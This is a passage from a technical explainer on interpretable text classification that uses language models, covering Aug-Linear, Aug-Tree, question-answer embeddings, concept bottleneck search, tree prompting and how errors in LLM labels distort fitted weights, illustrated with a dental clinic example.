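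The model also learns nothing about phrases missing from the training set. If the reviews contain "not good" but not "never good", the second phrase gets a weight of zero, because the model treats the two as unrelated.

### Aug-Linear, step by step

A language model can supply the missing connection between similar phrases. It represents any piece of text as an embedding, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. Aug-Linear uses these numbers to fit the weights of a bag-of-n-grams model. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, the preprint, called it Aug-GAM. It has five steps:

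1. Divide each text into words and list its n-grams. Cross-validation determines how long they may be.
2. Feed each n-gram through the language model on its own to get its embedding. Singh and colleagues used BERT, a fairly small language model from Google whose embeddings have 768 numbers.
3. Add up the embeddings of all the n-grams in a text, which gives one list of 768 numbers per text.
4. Fit a linear model to these sums, with a penalty on large weights. This produces a starting value β and one weight vector w, also of 768 numbers.
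5. Multiply each n-gram's embedding by w, number by number, and add up the products. Store the result in a dictionary as that n-gram's weight.

The last step works because multiplying a sum by w gives the same result as multiplying each part by w and then adding:

```
g(E[y]) = β + w·(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + …) = β + w·φ(x₁) + w·φ(x₂) + …
```

Here φ(x₁) is the embedding of the first n-gram. Suppose, in a toy example, that embeddings have only two numbers and the fitted w is (1, −1). The text "not good" contains three n-grams:

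| N-gram | Embedding | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |
| good | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| not good | (0.1, 1.2) | 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1 |
| Total | (1.1, 1.6) | −0.5 |

With a starting value of 0, a total of −0.5 gives a 38 per cent chance that the review is positive. The phrase's weight of −1.1 overstates its effect, because the weights of its two words raise the total to −0.5. Anyone reading the dictionary therefore has to add up overlapping entries to find a phrase's effect.

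The fitting procedure estimates 769 numbers regardless of how many n-grams the data contain, so including longer phrases causes less overfitting. The model can also assign weights to phrases that were not in the training data. If the embedding of "never good" were (0.2, 1.0), its weight would be −0.8, close to that of "not good".

### What separate embedding discards

Feeding each n-gram through BERT separately gives it the same embedding, and therefore the same weight, wherever it occurs, which keeps the model strictly additive. It is more common to feed the whole review through BERT and fit a linear model to the result. But BERT adjusts its representation of each word to the words around it, so "good" would contribute something different in every review and could not be given a single weight in a dictionary.

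An Aug-Linear model loses all context beyond the n-gram. For example, "Profit at the firm rose and costs at the firm fell" and "Costs at the firm rose and profit at the firm fell" have opposite meanings but contain the same words. Their bigrams are also the same, except that the first has "and costs" where the second has "and profit". An Aug-Linear model that uses words and bigrams will give the two sentences nearly equal totals, even though BERT itself could tell them apart.

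### Accuracy on four text datasets

Singh and colleagues tested Aug-Linear on Rotten Tomatoes and three other datasets. Financial PhraseBank contains sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative, SST2 consists of film-review sentences and phrases, and Emotion sorts tweets into six emotions. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each model classified correctly:

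| Model | Financial PhraseBank | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of n-grams | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| Aug-Linear, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 83.0 |
| Aug-Linear | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 39.6 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 45.1 | 64.5 |

Fine-tuned BERT, which is BERT trained further on a task's labelled examples, beats the bag of n-grams by about ten points on average. This gap is much wider than the gaps between good models on tabular data. Aug-Linear closes nearly half of it, remaining 4 to 6 points behind fine-tuned BERT. Almost all of Aug-Linear's gain comes from phrases, since the version restricted to single words does no better than the bag of n-grams. On the Emotion dataset, where phrases seem to matter less, Aug-Linear beats the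 bag of n-grams by only half a point.

Singh and colleagues describe two of the tasks as multi-class in one place, but elsewhere say they reduced them to two opposite classes. A note on their tree experiments suggests that they used the reduced versions only for the trees.

### How much of the gain depends on fine-tuning

These results also use embeddings from a fine-tuned BERT. According to an appendix to the preprint, accuracy with the ordinary BERT was 84.1 per cent on Financial PhraseBank, 78.1 on Rotten Tomatoes, 82.8 on SST2 and 67.1 on Emotion. The average of 78.0 is five points below the bag of n-grams, which the ordinary BERT embeddings beat only on Rotten Tomatoes. To get the full benefit, an analyst first has to train an opaque classifier on the same labels, or find one that somebody else has trained.

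Singh and colleagues took the second route and downloaded versions of BERT that other developers had fine-tuned. Financial PhraseBank has no standard test set, so those developers may have trained on some of the 1,140 sentences that Singh and colleagues later used for testing. If so, the scores of 98.0 and 92.8 are both too high. Such an overlap is less likely for the other three datasets, which come with fixed splits.

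Other embedding models gave mixed results, so an analyst has to try several. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, raised accuracy to 83.6 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes and 89.1 per cent on SST2 but reached only 77.8 per cent on Financial PhraseBank.

### Checking the weights

The dictionary can hold over 100,000 entries, about a thousandth of BERT's 110 million parameters but still too many for anyone to read through. A single prediction is much easier to check, because a 20-word sentence has 57 n-grams of up to three words and so at most 57 weights to look up and add. Removing the smaller half of the weights shortens the dictionary, and it improved accuracy on Emotion and Financial PhraseBank for a model with four-word phrases.

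Singh and colleagues compared the weights of an SST2 model with human scores for the same phrases. For words and bigrams, the rank correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary bag-of-bigrams model. They then used the model to infer weights for trigrams, which it had not been fitted on, and the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a bag-of-n-grams model fitted directly on trigrams.

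The second result is less impressive than it looks. Many of SST2's 67,349 training examples are phrases cut from longer sentences, which also explains why only 13 per cent of its trigrams occur just once. The fine-tuned BERT that supplied the embeddings had therefore probably seen many of these trigrams as separately labelled examples. A fairer test would use phrases neither model had seen.

Aug-Linear's dictionary gives a phrase like "not very good" one weight, which is the same in every sentence. This is a clear advantage over post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which divides the phrase's effect among its words differently from one sentence to the next.

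### Sending the hard cases to BERT

Analysts can combine Aug-Linear with fine-tuned BERT by sending a text to BERT only when the probability Aug-Linear gives its chosen class is below a threshold. When Aug-Linear handled half of the texts, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on average compared with using BERT for everything. Assigning half of the texts to Aug-Linear at random would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, half of the average gap between the models. The threshold works better than random assignment because Aug-Linear's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that its predictions are right about as often as the probabilities imply, so low probabilities mark the texts it is likely to get wrong.

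This arrangement saves computation and makes half of the decisions fully readable. But the other half are the difficult ones, which people are most likely to dispute. A clinic that has to justify its decisions to patients might prefer to have staff read those notes.

### Later language models

The comparisons with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and the smaller GPT-J, which averaged 40.9 per cent, were made in 2022, and both models' scores are now far out of date. Both models classified the texts from human-written prompts, without seeing any examples.

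In *FinSentLLM*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested newer OpenAI models on Financial PhraseBank. On sentences where at least 75 per cent of the human annotators agreed, GPT-5 classified 88.4 per cent correctly and GPT-4o mini 91.2 per cent. FinBERT, a BERT model adapted to finance, reached 94.7 per cent. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) gives the size of this subset as 3,453 sentences, the same number that Singh and colleagues split into training and test sets. Aug-Linear's 92.8 per cent is therefore still competitive, subject to the doubt about overlapping sentences. The comparison is loose because Aug-Linear learned from more than 2,000 labelled sentences, while the OpenAI models received only the instruction.

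FinBERT's lead has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that developers fine-tuned several finance models on this same dataset. On the 2,264 sentences where all annotators agreed, it found no significant difference between Qwen 2.5, a general language model that scored 92.1 per cent, and FinBERT-Tone, another finance model, which scored 91.7 per cent.

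*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets, including SST2. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often better, and they cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much to run. But the SST2 training, validation and test sets add up to 67,349 examples, the size of the original training set. If that set was split at random, a model could train on a phrase and then be tested on the sentence it came from, which would favour fine-tuning.

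*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models without task-specific training on 22 datasets, including Rotten Tomatoes, Financial PhraseBank and Emotion. The best model had an average F1 of 0.72, and language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached at most 0.67. Smaller language models given only the category names are evidently still unreliable across a wide range of tasks.

None of these studies tested Aug-Linear, but they suggest that its lead over large language models has shrunk or disappeared on some tasks, and that fine-tuned BERT is still a reasonable reference for measuring how much less accurate the dictionary is.

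### Aug-Tree: splits on groups of phrases

Aug-Tree applies a similar idea to decision trees, but instead of embeddings it uses phrases that the language model writes. It would extend the clinic's split on "bus" with phrases such as "needs a lift". A note goes to the "yes" side if it contains any of the phrases.

After CART picks the first n-gram, Aug-Tree prompts a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) for 100 similar phrases and tries adding them one at a time. It drops any phrase that raises the impurity of the split.

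In an invented example, 20 of 100 booking notes come from patients who missed their appointments. The word "bus" appears in ten of the notes, and six of those ten patients missed their appointments.

| Phrase tried | Additional notes | Missed among them | Impurity decrease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 10 | 6 | 1.78 | chosen by CART |
| needs a lift | 5 | 3 | 2.82 | kept |
| will walk | 10 | 1 | 1.33 | dropped |
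| tram | 0 | 0 | 2.82 | no effect on the split |

By this rule, "tram" should stay, because a phrase that appears in no training note cannot raise the impurity. It might then help with future notes. But the preprint's figures make it unlikely that such phrases stayed. On average, 83.3 different candidates remained after Singh and colleagues removed duplicates, and only 0.8 passed the screening. That number would surely have been much higher if phrases missing from the training data had stayed. Most splits therefore gained one extra phrase or none, and a tree built this way has little advantage on vocabulary that is new to it.

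Aug-Tree's improvement over CART was modest but appeared on every dataset. These are the AUCs of single trees, with Emotion and Financial PhraseBank reduced to two classes:

| Tree | Emotion | Financial PhraseBank | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.574 | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.636 |
| Aug-Tree | 0.680 | 0.825 | 0.622 | 0.673 |

An AUC of 0.62 is not much better than guessing. Aug-Tree classified 61.3 per cent of Rotten Tomatoes test sentences correctly, compared with 75.0 per cent for the plain bag of n-grams. A small tree checks only a few phrases along each path, and most review sentences contain none of them. For classifying short texts, a linear model is the better choice unless small size matters more than accuracy.

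Singh and colleagues also asked three doctoral students to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the surviving phrases matched the original ones. The average rating was above 4 on every dataset, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. But a phrase can be close in meaning and still be wrong for the split. In the financial data, Aug-Tree extended "increased" with "widened", which in company reports often describes a loss. The tree shows each phrase, so an analyst can spot this one and look up the sentences that contain it.

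In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to propose reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as a review being positive because of the plot, and to write artificial examples of each. A Tsetlin machine, which learns combinations of words that vote for or against a class, trains on these examples. The words it relies on most, such as "twist" and "engaging" for the plot, become extra features for a second machine that learns from real texts. Gao and colleagues report accuracy comparable to BERT's with no language model at prediction time. Each word combination is readable, but the first machine learns 150 of them for each reason, so the full set is long.

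### Predicting brain activity

Singh and colleagues also used Aug-Linear to study how the brain responds to language. One person listened to hours of spoken stories in a scanner that measured activity in 95,556 voxels, small blocks of the brain. The team fitted one model per voxel on 9,461 time points to predict its activity from the 20 preceding words, leaving out the four most recent because the scanner's signal lags behind the sound. They tested the models on 291 time points from a story not used in training.

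The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.062 for Aug-Linear and 0.053 for BERT. Most voxels were hard to predict with any method, so the best 1 per cent are more informative. On those, Aug-Linear reached 0.586 and BERT 0.524. BERT was a weak baseline, though, since an older word-based model reached 0.529 on the same measure. The team chose the best voxels by their test scores, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

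The fitted weights suggest what individual voxels respond to. In the best-predicted voxel, phrases such as "are you sure" and "wow I never" had the largest weights, which points to questioning and disbelief. In two other voxels, Aug-Tree predicted better than Aug-Linear. These voxels seemed to respond when the story contained "says" as well as "me" or "you", which could be too far apart to fit in one n-gram. Singh and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses for further scanning experiments. With one listener and tens of thousands of voxels to choose from, some striking examples could arise by chance.

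### What stays opaque

The weight of an n-gram in Aug-Linear is the dot product of two uninterpretable vectors of 768 numbers each. A reader can see that "not good" has a weight of −1.1, but not why BERT's embedding of the phrase leads to that weight. An analyst can still compare the weight with the labels of the training texts that contain the phrase, ask an expert whether its sign and size make sense, and change it if they don't. As with the asthma term in a pneumonia model, changing one weight may not remove an effect, because other entries may carry it too. For example, setting the weight of "night shift" to zero leaves the weights of "shift" and "works nights" unchanged.

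Weights for phrases outside the training data are harder to check, because no labelled examples contain those phrases. These weights come entirely from the embedding model, so they can reflect any associations it learned, such as between surnames and moods. Inferring a weight for a new phrase also requires running the embedding model at prediction time, so the system is no longer a fixed dictionary. An analyst can avoid this by giving unknown phrases a weight of zero, but should then measure accuracy with that rule in place, because most trigrams in a new text may be unknown.

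Neither Aug-Linear nor Aug-Tree can link "my brother drives me when he's free" to the same difficulty unless it has learned weights or phrases that cover those words. Question features can make that link because a language model reads each new note in full.

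## Using a language model's answers to questions as features

A question feature is a column whose value is a language model's yes/no answer to a written question about each text. Suppose the dental clinic asks three questions about every booking note and fits a linear model to the answers, with a starting value of −1.6. The weights are invented:

| Question | Weight for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does the patient mention trouble getting here? | +0.9 |
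| Does the patient sound unsure about the date? | +0.6 |
| Does the patient mention pain? | −0.7 |

For the note "tooth is agony, my brother drives me when he's free", the answers are yes, no and yes. The total is −1.6 + 0.9 − 0.7 = −1.4, which gives a 20 per cent chance of a missed appointment. A language model has to read every new note, which isn't necessary with Aug-Linear or Aug-Tree.

Benara and colleagues call their version of this method QA-Emb, for question-answering embeddings. Each number in the embedding is the answer to one question, so a person can tell what it stands for. The analyst chooses the questions and fits the linear model without changing the language model.

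### Proposing questions and discarding most of them

Nobody can search every possible question, so Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write a long list and then pruned it. To predict brain activity, they used six prompts, which produced 674 questions. The prompts asked GPT-4 to draw on its knowledge of neuroscience, brainstorm properties of sentences in stories, summarise examples from the data, and imitate explanations of single voxels from earlier research. An analyst could also show the language model the texts that the current model predicts worst and ask for questions about them, much as boosting concentrates on the remaining errors.

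They pruned the questions with the elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. They then fitted a ridge regression to the remaining questions. A stronger elastic net penalty leaves fewer questions, so the analyst can choose the length of the list.

A language model can do the pruning too. The team had GPT-4 write 25 questions for each of four text-classification datasets and pooled them into one list of 100. GPT-4 then picked the questions relevant to each dataset, about 26 on average. Pruning doubled a score of how well the embeddings separated the classes, from 0.095 to 0.191, but most of the gain came from film reviews and financial news. The score hardly changed on the Emotion tweets.

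### Predicting brain activity from 29 questions

The brain data came from three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. For every moment in a story, two small language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered the questions about the preceding ten words, and the team averaged their answers. The team tested the fitted models on two other stories.

The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.116. This was 5 per cent better than a model built on BERT's embeddings and 7 per cent worse than the best one built on the internal representations of a LLaMA model. The main transparent alternative was Eng1000, an older set of 985 features based on which words tend to occur together. Benara and colleagues report an improvement of 26 per cent over Eng1000, but the averages in another of their comparisons, 0.114 and 0.097, give about 18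 per cent.

The argument for readability depends on the pruned model, which uses only 29 questions. For the listener whose brain activity was easiest to predict, it reached a correlation of 0.122, slightly above the 0.118 from all 985 Eng1000 features. The full list of questions reached 0.136, so pruning lowered the correlation by about a tenth.

The weights can also be mapped onto the brain. The weights for "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?" were high in areas that neuroscientists already associate with places, and the pattern was similar in the two listeners whose responses were predicted best. A question about physical actions had its largest weights on the right side of the brain, which earlier research does not clearly explain. This could be a real finding or an artifact of the language model's answers.

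The method did worse at search. Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 write 2,000 questions about search queries and matched 4,000 queries to documents by their answers to these questions. The average score for ranking the right document near the top was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for BM25, a standard formula that counts matching words. Combining the two methods gave 0.80.

### Answering the questions cheaply

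QA-Emb needs one answer per question for every text, so 674 questions about 10,000 notes require 6.74 million answers. Distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, reduces this computation. Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa to give all 674 answers in a single pass, using LLaMA-3 8B's answers to about 123,000 ten-word passages. RoBERTa matched LLaMA's answers 88.5 per cent of the time on the test stories. Its answers predicted brain responses almost as well as LLaMA's, with a correlation of 0.111 against 0.114, probably because each prediction draws on many questions and passages, so single mistakes average out. Mistakes would not average out in this way in a model with only three questions.

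In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced CQG-MBQA, a method that produces embeddings for general use rather than for predicting a particular outcome. They estimated that having GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million web passages would cost $244,551. Instead, they collected its answers for about 1,000 texts per question and trained one small classifier per question on top of an existing embedding model. The classifiers answer all the questions about all the passages for about $41 and match GPT-4o mini's answers 96 per cent of the time.

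A match rate like this can make the small model look better than it is, just as the error rate on the stroke data did for a model that never predicted a stroke. For any question that matters, the analyst needs to check the rate separately for "yes" and "no" answers.

### Writing questions that tell texts apart

Sun and colleagues also changed how the questions are written. They found that questions like those in QA-Emb are often generic and get a "yes" for too many texts. Their method works by contrast:

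1. Sort a large collection of texts into clusters with similar embeddings.
2. For each cluster, give a language model some texts from inside it, some from neighbouring clusters and some from anywhere else. Ask for questions whose answer is "yes" only for the texts from inside.
3. Test each question on fresh texts. Its quality is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside it.
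4. Keep the best questions from each cluster, and drop any that are nearly the same as one already kept.

The toy example's task is to distinguish whales and dolphins from sharks, rays, giraffes, deer, eagles and hawks. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes, but a question about echolocation separates the whales and dolphins from the rest.

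The gain over QA-Emb's way of writing questions was large. Sun and colleagues put both sets of questions through the same kind of small classifier and compared them on three tasks, each averaged over seven datasets. All scores run up to 100:

| Embedding | Judging similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written as in QA-Emb | 65.2 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
| CQG-MBQA | 77.6 | 30.3 | 35.5 |
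| OpenAI's opaque embedding | 82.3 | 62.1 | 43.1 |

BM25 scored 48.0 on search, so counting words still beat asking questions there.

These embeddings are much harder to read than the 29-question brain model, although each question is readable on its own. To see why two texts score as similar, a person has to look at every question answered "yes" for both. That was 449 questions on average, down from 1,467 with the QA-Emb questions but still more than most people would read to understand one comparison. Quality levelled off only at around 3,000 questions in total.

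Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to give the reader fewer questions to read. They split 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then split each cluster into five, three times in succession, to make four levels. At every level they write questions with Sun and colleagues' method, which gives 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. They then match each question to a parent question from the level above, choosing the one that a language-inference model rates as most likely to follow from it. The computation still uses the answers to the detailed questions, but the reader sees the parent questions, and several detailed questions often share a parent.

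Performance stays the same because the embedding hasn't changed, and the reader has fewer questions to look at. The third level best balanced accuracy against the amount of reading, since the fourth added a lot of reading but improved accuracy only a little. When Oda and colleagues allowed only a few questions and counted an answer as "yes" only at high confidence, broad questions also worked better than the same number of detailed ones.

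The parent questions only approximately summarize the detailed ones. For many pairs of levels, the inference model classified a little over two-thirds of the detailed questions as implying their parent. In one example from the paper, a question about whether a text concerns health has the parent "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" Oda and colleagues measured the burden on readers by counting questions and note that a fuller evaluation with people is still needed.

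The same example casts doubt on the answers themselves. One of the texts is an eight-word search query about what level of blood pressure is too low. The classifier answered "yes" when asked whether this "article" was likely to be used in academic settings or coursework.

### Searching for questions while fitting the model

A concept bottleneck model first reduces an input to a few readable concepts, then predicts from those alone. The clinic's three questions and their weights form such a model. Analysts usually choose the candidate concepts beforehand, and if they leave out an important one, the model can be inaccurate and can mislead people about which concepts matter.

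Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, keep revising the list during fitting. Singh and Tan, two of the developers of FIGS, are among the co-authors. The method, BC-LLM, starts with a handful of questions and repeats these steps:

1. Remove one question from the current set.
2. Take a random part of the data, such as half, and find the phrases that best predict the outcome there once the remaining questions are accounted for.
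3. Show these phrases to a language model and ask it for replacement questions.
4. Have the language model answer the new questions for every text.
5. Use the rest of the data to decide between the new question and the old one.

In its simplest form, the decision in step 5 follows this rule:

```
chance of accepting = min(1, P(held-out outcomes | new set) / P(held-out outcomes | old set))
```

If the held-out outcomes are three times as probable under the old set of questions, the new question still has a one-in-three chance of being accepted, which keeps the search from settling too early. The language model sees only part of the data when it proposes questions, because seeing all of it would leave nothing to test the proposals on, and seeing none would lead it to propose too many irrelevant questions. Feng and colleagues typically used about five questions and five passes through the set,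 so the language model answered far fewer questions than it would with a fixed list of hundreds.

They prove that with enough data the method settles on the set of concepts that predicts best, even if the language model's first proposals are poor. The guarantee has a gap that matters for transparency, because the proof represents each concept by the language model's answers to it. If those answers are systematically wrong, the method still settles on the questions whose answers predict best.

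BC-LLM classified 68.0 per cent of bird photographs correctly, compared with 66.4 per cent for a neural network and 65.8 per cent for a bottleneck model using features labelled by hand. The margins of error overlap heavily, so this is evidence that a model using a handful of questions can be about as accurate as the other two. In a simulation, Feng and colleagues generated outcomes from five facts in real hospital notes, such as whether the patient smoked. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcomes as well as a model given the right five questions.

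Their test on real outcomes was smaller. A hospital's model for predicting which heart-failure patients would return had an AUC of 0.60. Adding the answers to four questions about the clinical notes raised it to 0.64 on 500 test patients, with an error range of 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the questions at 2.5 out of 3 on average, and no other method's features averaged more than 2.1. The hospital could also act on some of the questions, for example by making sure staff had booked a follow-up appointment.

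BC-LLM averages its predictions over all the sets of questions it went through, so a reader has more than one short list to read. In the hospital example, each set had four questions, and at least ten different questions appeared across the sets. A question about past drug use was in 76 per cent of the sets.

Feng and colleagues also warn against replacing yes/no answers with scores between 0 and 1. Asked whether a bird with a blue breast has a grey breast, a person would say no, but a model might give 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is grey. The linear model can then use the 0.2 as a hint about something the question doesn't mention. They still let the language model give a probability when it is unsure. For a photograph of a dog in rainbow-coloured wings, it gave 0.5 for "vibrant feathers", which is a useful sign that a person should check the photograph.

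### Trees with a prompt at every split

The methods so far all ask every question about every text, whereas a decision tree asks only the questions on the path the text follows. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) builds a tree in which each split is a prompt, and the language model's response determines which branch the text takes. CART chooses the prompts and their order from labelled examples.

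There are three ways to make the prompts. The standard version fills each prompt with random labelled examples from the training data. Another uses instructions written by people and paraphrased by GPT-3.5. A third runs iPrompt at each node to find a question suited to the texts that reach it.

These are average accuracies over 13 text-classification datasets, in per cent, for the standard version:

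| Language model | One prompt with examples | Tree of prompts | Calls per text for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 45.6 | 66.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 51.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-J | 69.7 | 82.9 | 8.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 73.1 | 84.8 | 6.6 |

The tree benefits from using many more labelled examples than fit into one prompt, but fine-tuning uses them too and often works better. Morris and colleagues list results for both methods on eleven datasets, and a single tree using GPT-2 Large beat fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on three of them. On the Emotion tweets, the tree reached 46 per cent and the fine-tuned model reached 82. All these language models are old and small, and the method helps less when a model can already do the task from one instruction.

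Only some of these trees are readable. As Morris and colleagues say, a reader can't tell what a split tests when it consists of a few random examples. Trees whose splits are written instructions are readable, and on four datasets they were also more accurate than trees whose splits are examples.

A readable split can mislead because CART keeps a prompt if the responses separate the classes, whether or not they are correct. For example, the first split in a tree for classifying tweets might be on whether the emotion is love, and a small language model might answer "yes" for most cheerful tweets. The split would still be useful, but a person who took the question literally would misunderstand what the tree does.

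### What wrong answers do to a weight

The weight on a question describes the language model's answers, but readers take it as a statement about the patients. That reading is accurate only to the extent that the answers are correct.

If half of the clinic's patients have trouble getting there, and 40 per cent of them miss their appointments compared with 20 per cent of the others, the true difference is 20 points. If 10 per cent of the answers are then flipped at random, one in ten patients recorded as "yes" is really a "no", so 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 per cent of the "yes" group miss their appointments. In the "no" group, 22 per cent do. The measured difference is 16 points, 80 per cent of its true size.

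Errors shrink the difference more when one answer is rare. If only 100 of 1,000 patients have trouble getting there, flipping 10 per cent of the answers leaves 90 true "yes" answers and adds 90 false ones from the other 900 patients. Half of the "yes" group is then wrong, and the difference falls to about 10 points.

Random errors in a language model's answers mostly hide effects, but errors that are more common for some kinds of patient can create false ones. Suppose trouble getting to an appointment has no effect on attendance, and 30 per cent of patients mention it whether they turn up or not. The language model also mistakes anxiety for trouble getting there, and patients who go on to miss their appointments write more anxious notes. Among notes that don't mention trouble, it wrongly answers "yes" for 20 per cent of those from patients who missed and 5 per cent of those from patients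 who came. With 200 missed appointments in 1,000, that makes 56 wrong answers, so the language model is right 94 per cent of the time. Yet the rate of missed appointments is about 7 points higher among patients with a "yes" than among those with a "no", when the true difference is zero.

Errors in the language model's answers can even reverse the direction of a small effect. Suppose 35 per cent of the patients who missed their appointments had mentioned trouble getting there, compared with 30 per cent of those who came. Suppose also that patients who plan to come ask about parking, and the language model mistakenly counts 15 per cent of their other notes as mentioning trouble. If it makes no other errors, it will report trouble for 40.5 per cent of the patients who came, more than the 35 per cent for those who missed.

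| Errors in the answers | Share wrong | True difference | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, half of patients truly "yes" | 10% | +20 points | +16 |
| Random, a tenth of patients truly "yes" | 10% | +20 | +10 |
| More false "yes" among patients who missed | 5.6% | 0 | +7 |
| False "yes" only among patients who came | 8.4% | +4 | −4 |

None of this has to harm the predictions. If the language model makes the same mistakes on new notes, the clinic can still use the −4 point weight that came from parking questions to decide whom to phone, but it is a bad guide to whether to pay for taxis.

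### How often the conclusions change in practice

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in social science, where researchers now use language models to label texts. The paper repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 language models and several prompts each. It tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group of texts than in another", both with human labels and with the language model's.

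The conclusions were wrong about 31 per cent of the time for the best models and about 50 per cent for the smallest. These figures average how often the language model's labels showed a difference that the human labels did not, and how often they missed or reversed one that the human labels did show. Random guessing would score about 63 per cent. Missed differences were the most common error, as would be expected if the labelling mistakes were random. Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41 to 77 per cent on average.

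The risk of a wrong conclusion depended most on how close the result was to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Near that threshold, about 70 per cent of conclusions were wrong. The language model's accuracy on the labelling task explained surprisingly little of the risk, and the choice of prompt explained even less.

Anyone who picks the model and prompt after seeing the results can get almost any answer. In 68 per cent of the cases with a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant difference in the opposite direction.

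Baumann and colleagues used the language model's label as the outcome, whereas QA-Emb uses it as a feature. For one yes/no label and one yes/no group, swapping the outcome and the feature leaves the odds ratio unchanged, so the warning also applies to interpreting a single weight. The rates apply less well, partly because some of the risk comes from the significance threshold, where a tiny change in the data can change whether a result is significant. A fitted model has no such threshold. The team also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the remaining texts were probably easier to label than a clinic's notes. Their models were no newer than GPT-4o and Qwen 3, and stronger models should make fewer mistakes.

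Benara and colleagues tested four language models on 54 yes/no datasets and found that errors also vary greatly between questions. Average accuracy was fairly high, with GPT-4 slightly ahead. But on "Is the input about math research?" the models did little better than guessing, because they also answered yes for chemistry and other texts full of numbers.

### Checks before trusting a weight

The most useful check is to audit the answers by hand, one question at a time. For each question, the clinic draws perhaps 50 notes that got a "yes" and 50 that got a "no", and a receptionist answers the question for each note without seeing the language model's answer or whether the patient came. The clinic then counts the model's mistakes separately for patients who came and patients who missed, because errors are dangerous when they are more common in one group. A hundred notes give only a rough estimate,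 because ten mistakes in a random hundred are compatible with a true error rate from 5 to 18 per cent.

The need for audits also limits how many questions a model can have. Auditing 29 questions on 100 notes each takes 2,900 human answers, which is a few days' work. Auditing 3,000 questions the same way would take 300,000 answers, which nobody will do.

The human answers can also help correct for the language model's errors. If the audit suggests that errors are random and affect 10 per cent of the answers to a balanced question, dividing the measured difference by 0.8 recovers its true size on average. Baumann and colleagues tested more formal corrections that combine a few human labels with many from a language model. These brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives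 about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when the team mixed human and language-model labels without a correction. A small hand-labelled sample may therefore be better for testing whether one factor matters.

To test how much a weight depends on phrasing, the clinic writes five versions of "Does the patient mention trouble getting here?" and refits the model on the answers to each. If the weight changes sign, or the answers change for many notes, the question is too vague and needs a definition, for instance one that says asking about parking doesn't count. The clinic should choose the final wording before it looks at the weights, or report all five versions.

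The clinic also has to repeat the checks whenever the language model changes. A new version may answer more accurately and still make the predictions worse, because the weights were fitted to the old version's mistakes. A provider may update a hosted model without much notice. If the clinic keeps a few hundred notes with their saved answers, it can rerun the questions, see which answers have changed, and refit the weights if many have. It can avoid surprise updates by running an open model on its own computer.

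## Having a language model write the rules

The clinic can avoid auditing thousands of answers if a language model writes the rules once, as program code, and is not used for later predictions. Kumar and colleagues built CLIPPER, a learner of this kind, by changing one step of SLIPPER, the boosting method from 1999. CLIPPER uses a language model to write each new rule, whereas SLIPPER searches through combinations of conditions to find it.

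### One round of CLIPPER

Every training case has a weight, as in SLIPPER. An ordinary program, the harness, runs the rounds:

1. The harness draws up to 100 training cases, favouring those with large weights, and gives the language model a table of them with their labels and weights.
2. The language model writes one rule as a short Python function that joins several conditions with "and".
3. The harness runs the function on every training case, including those the language model never saw. It adds up the weight p of the "yes" cases that the rule covers and the weight q of the "no" cases.
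4. If the rule passes a test, the harness keeps it with SLIPPER's score, ½·ln(p/q). If not, the harness drops the rule and adjusts the default score.
5. The harness reweights the cases as SLIPPER does and draws the next sample by the new weights.

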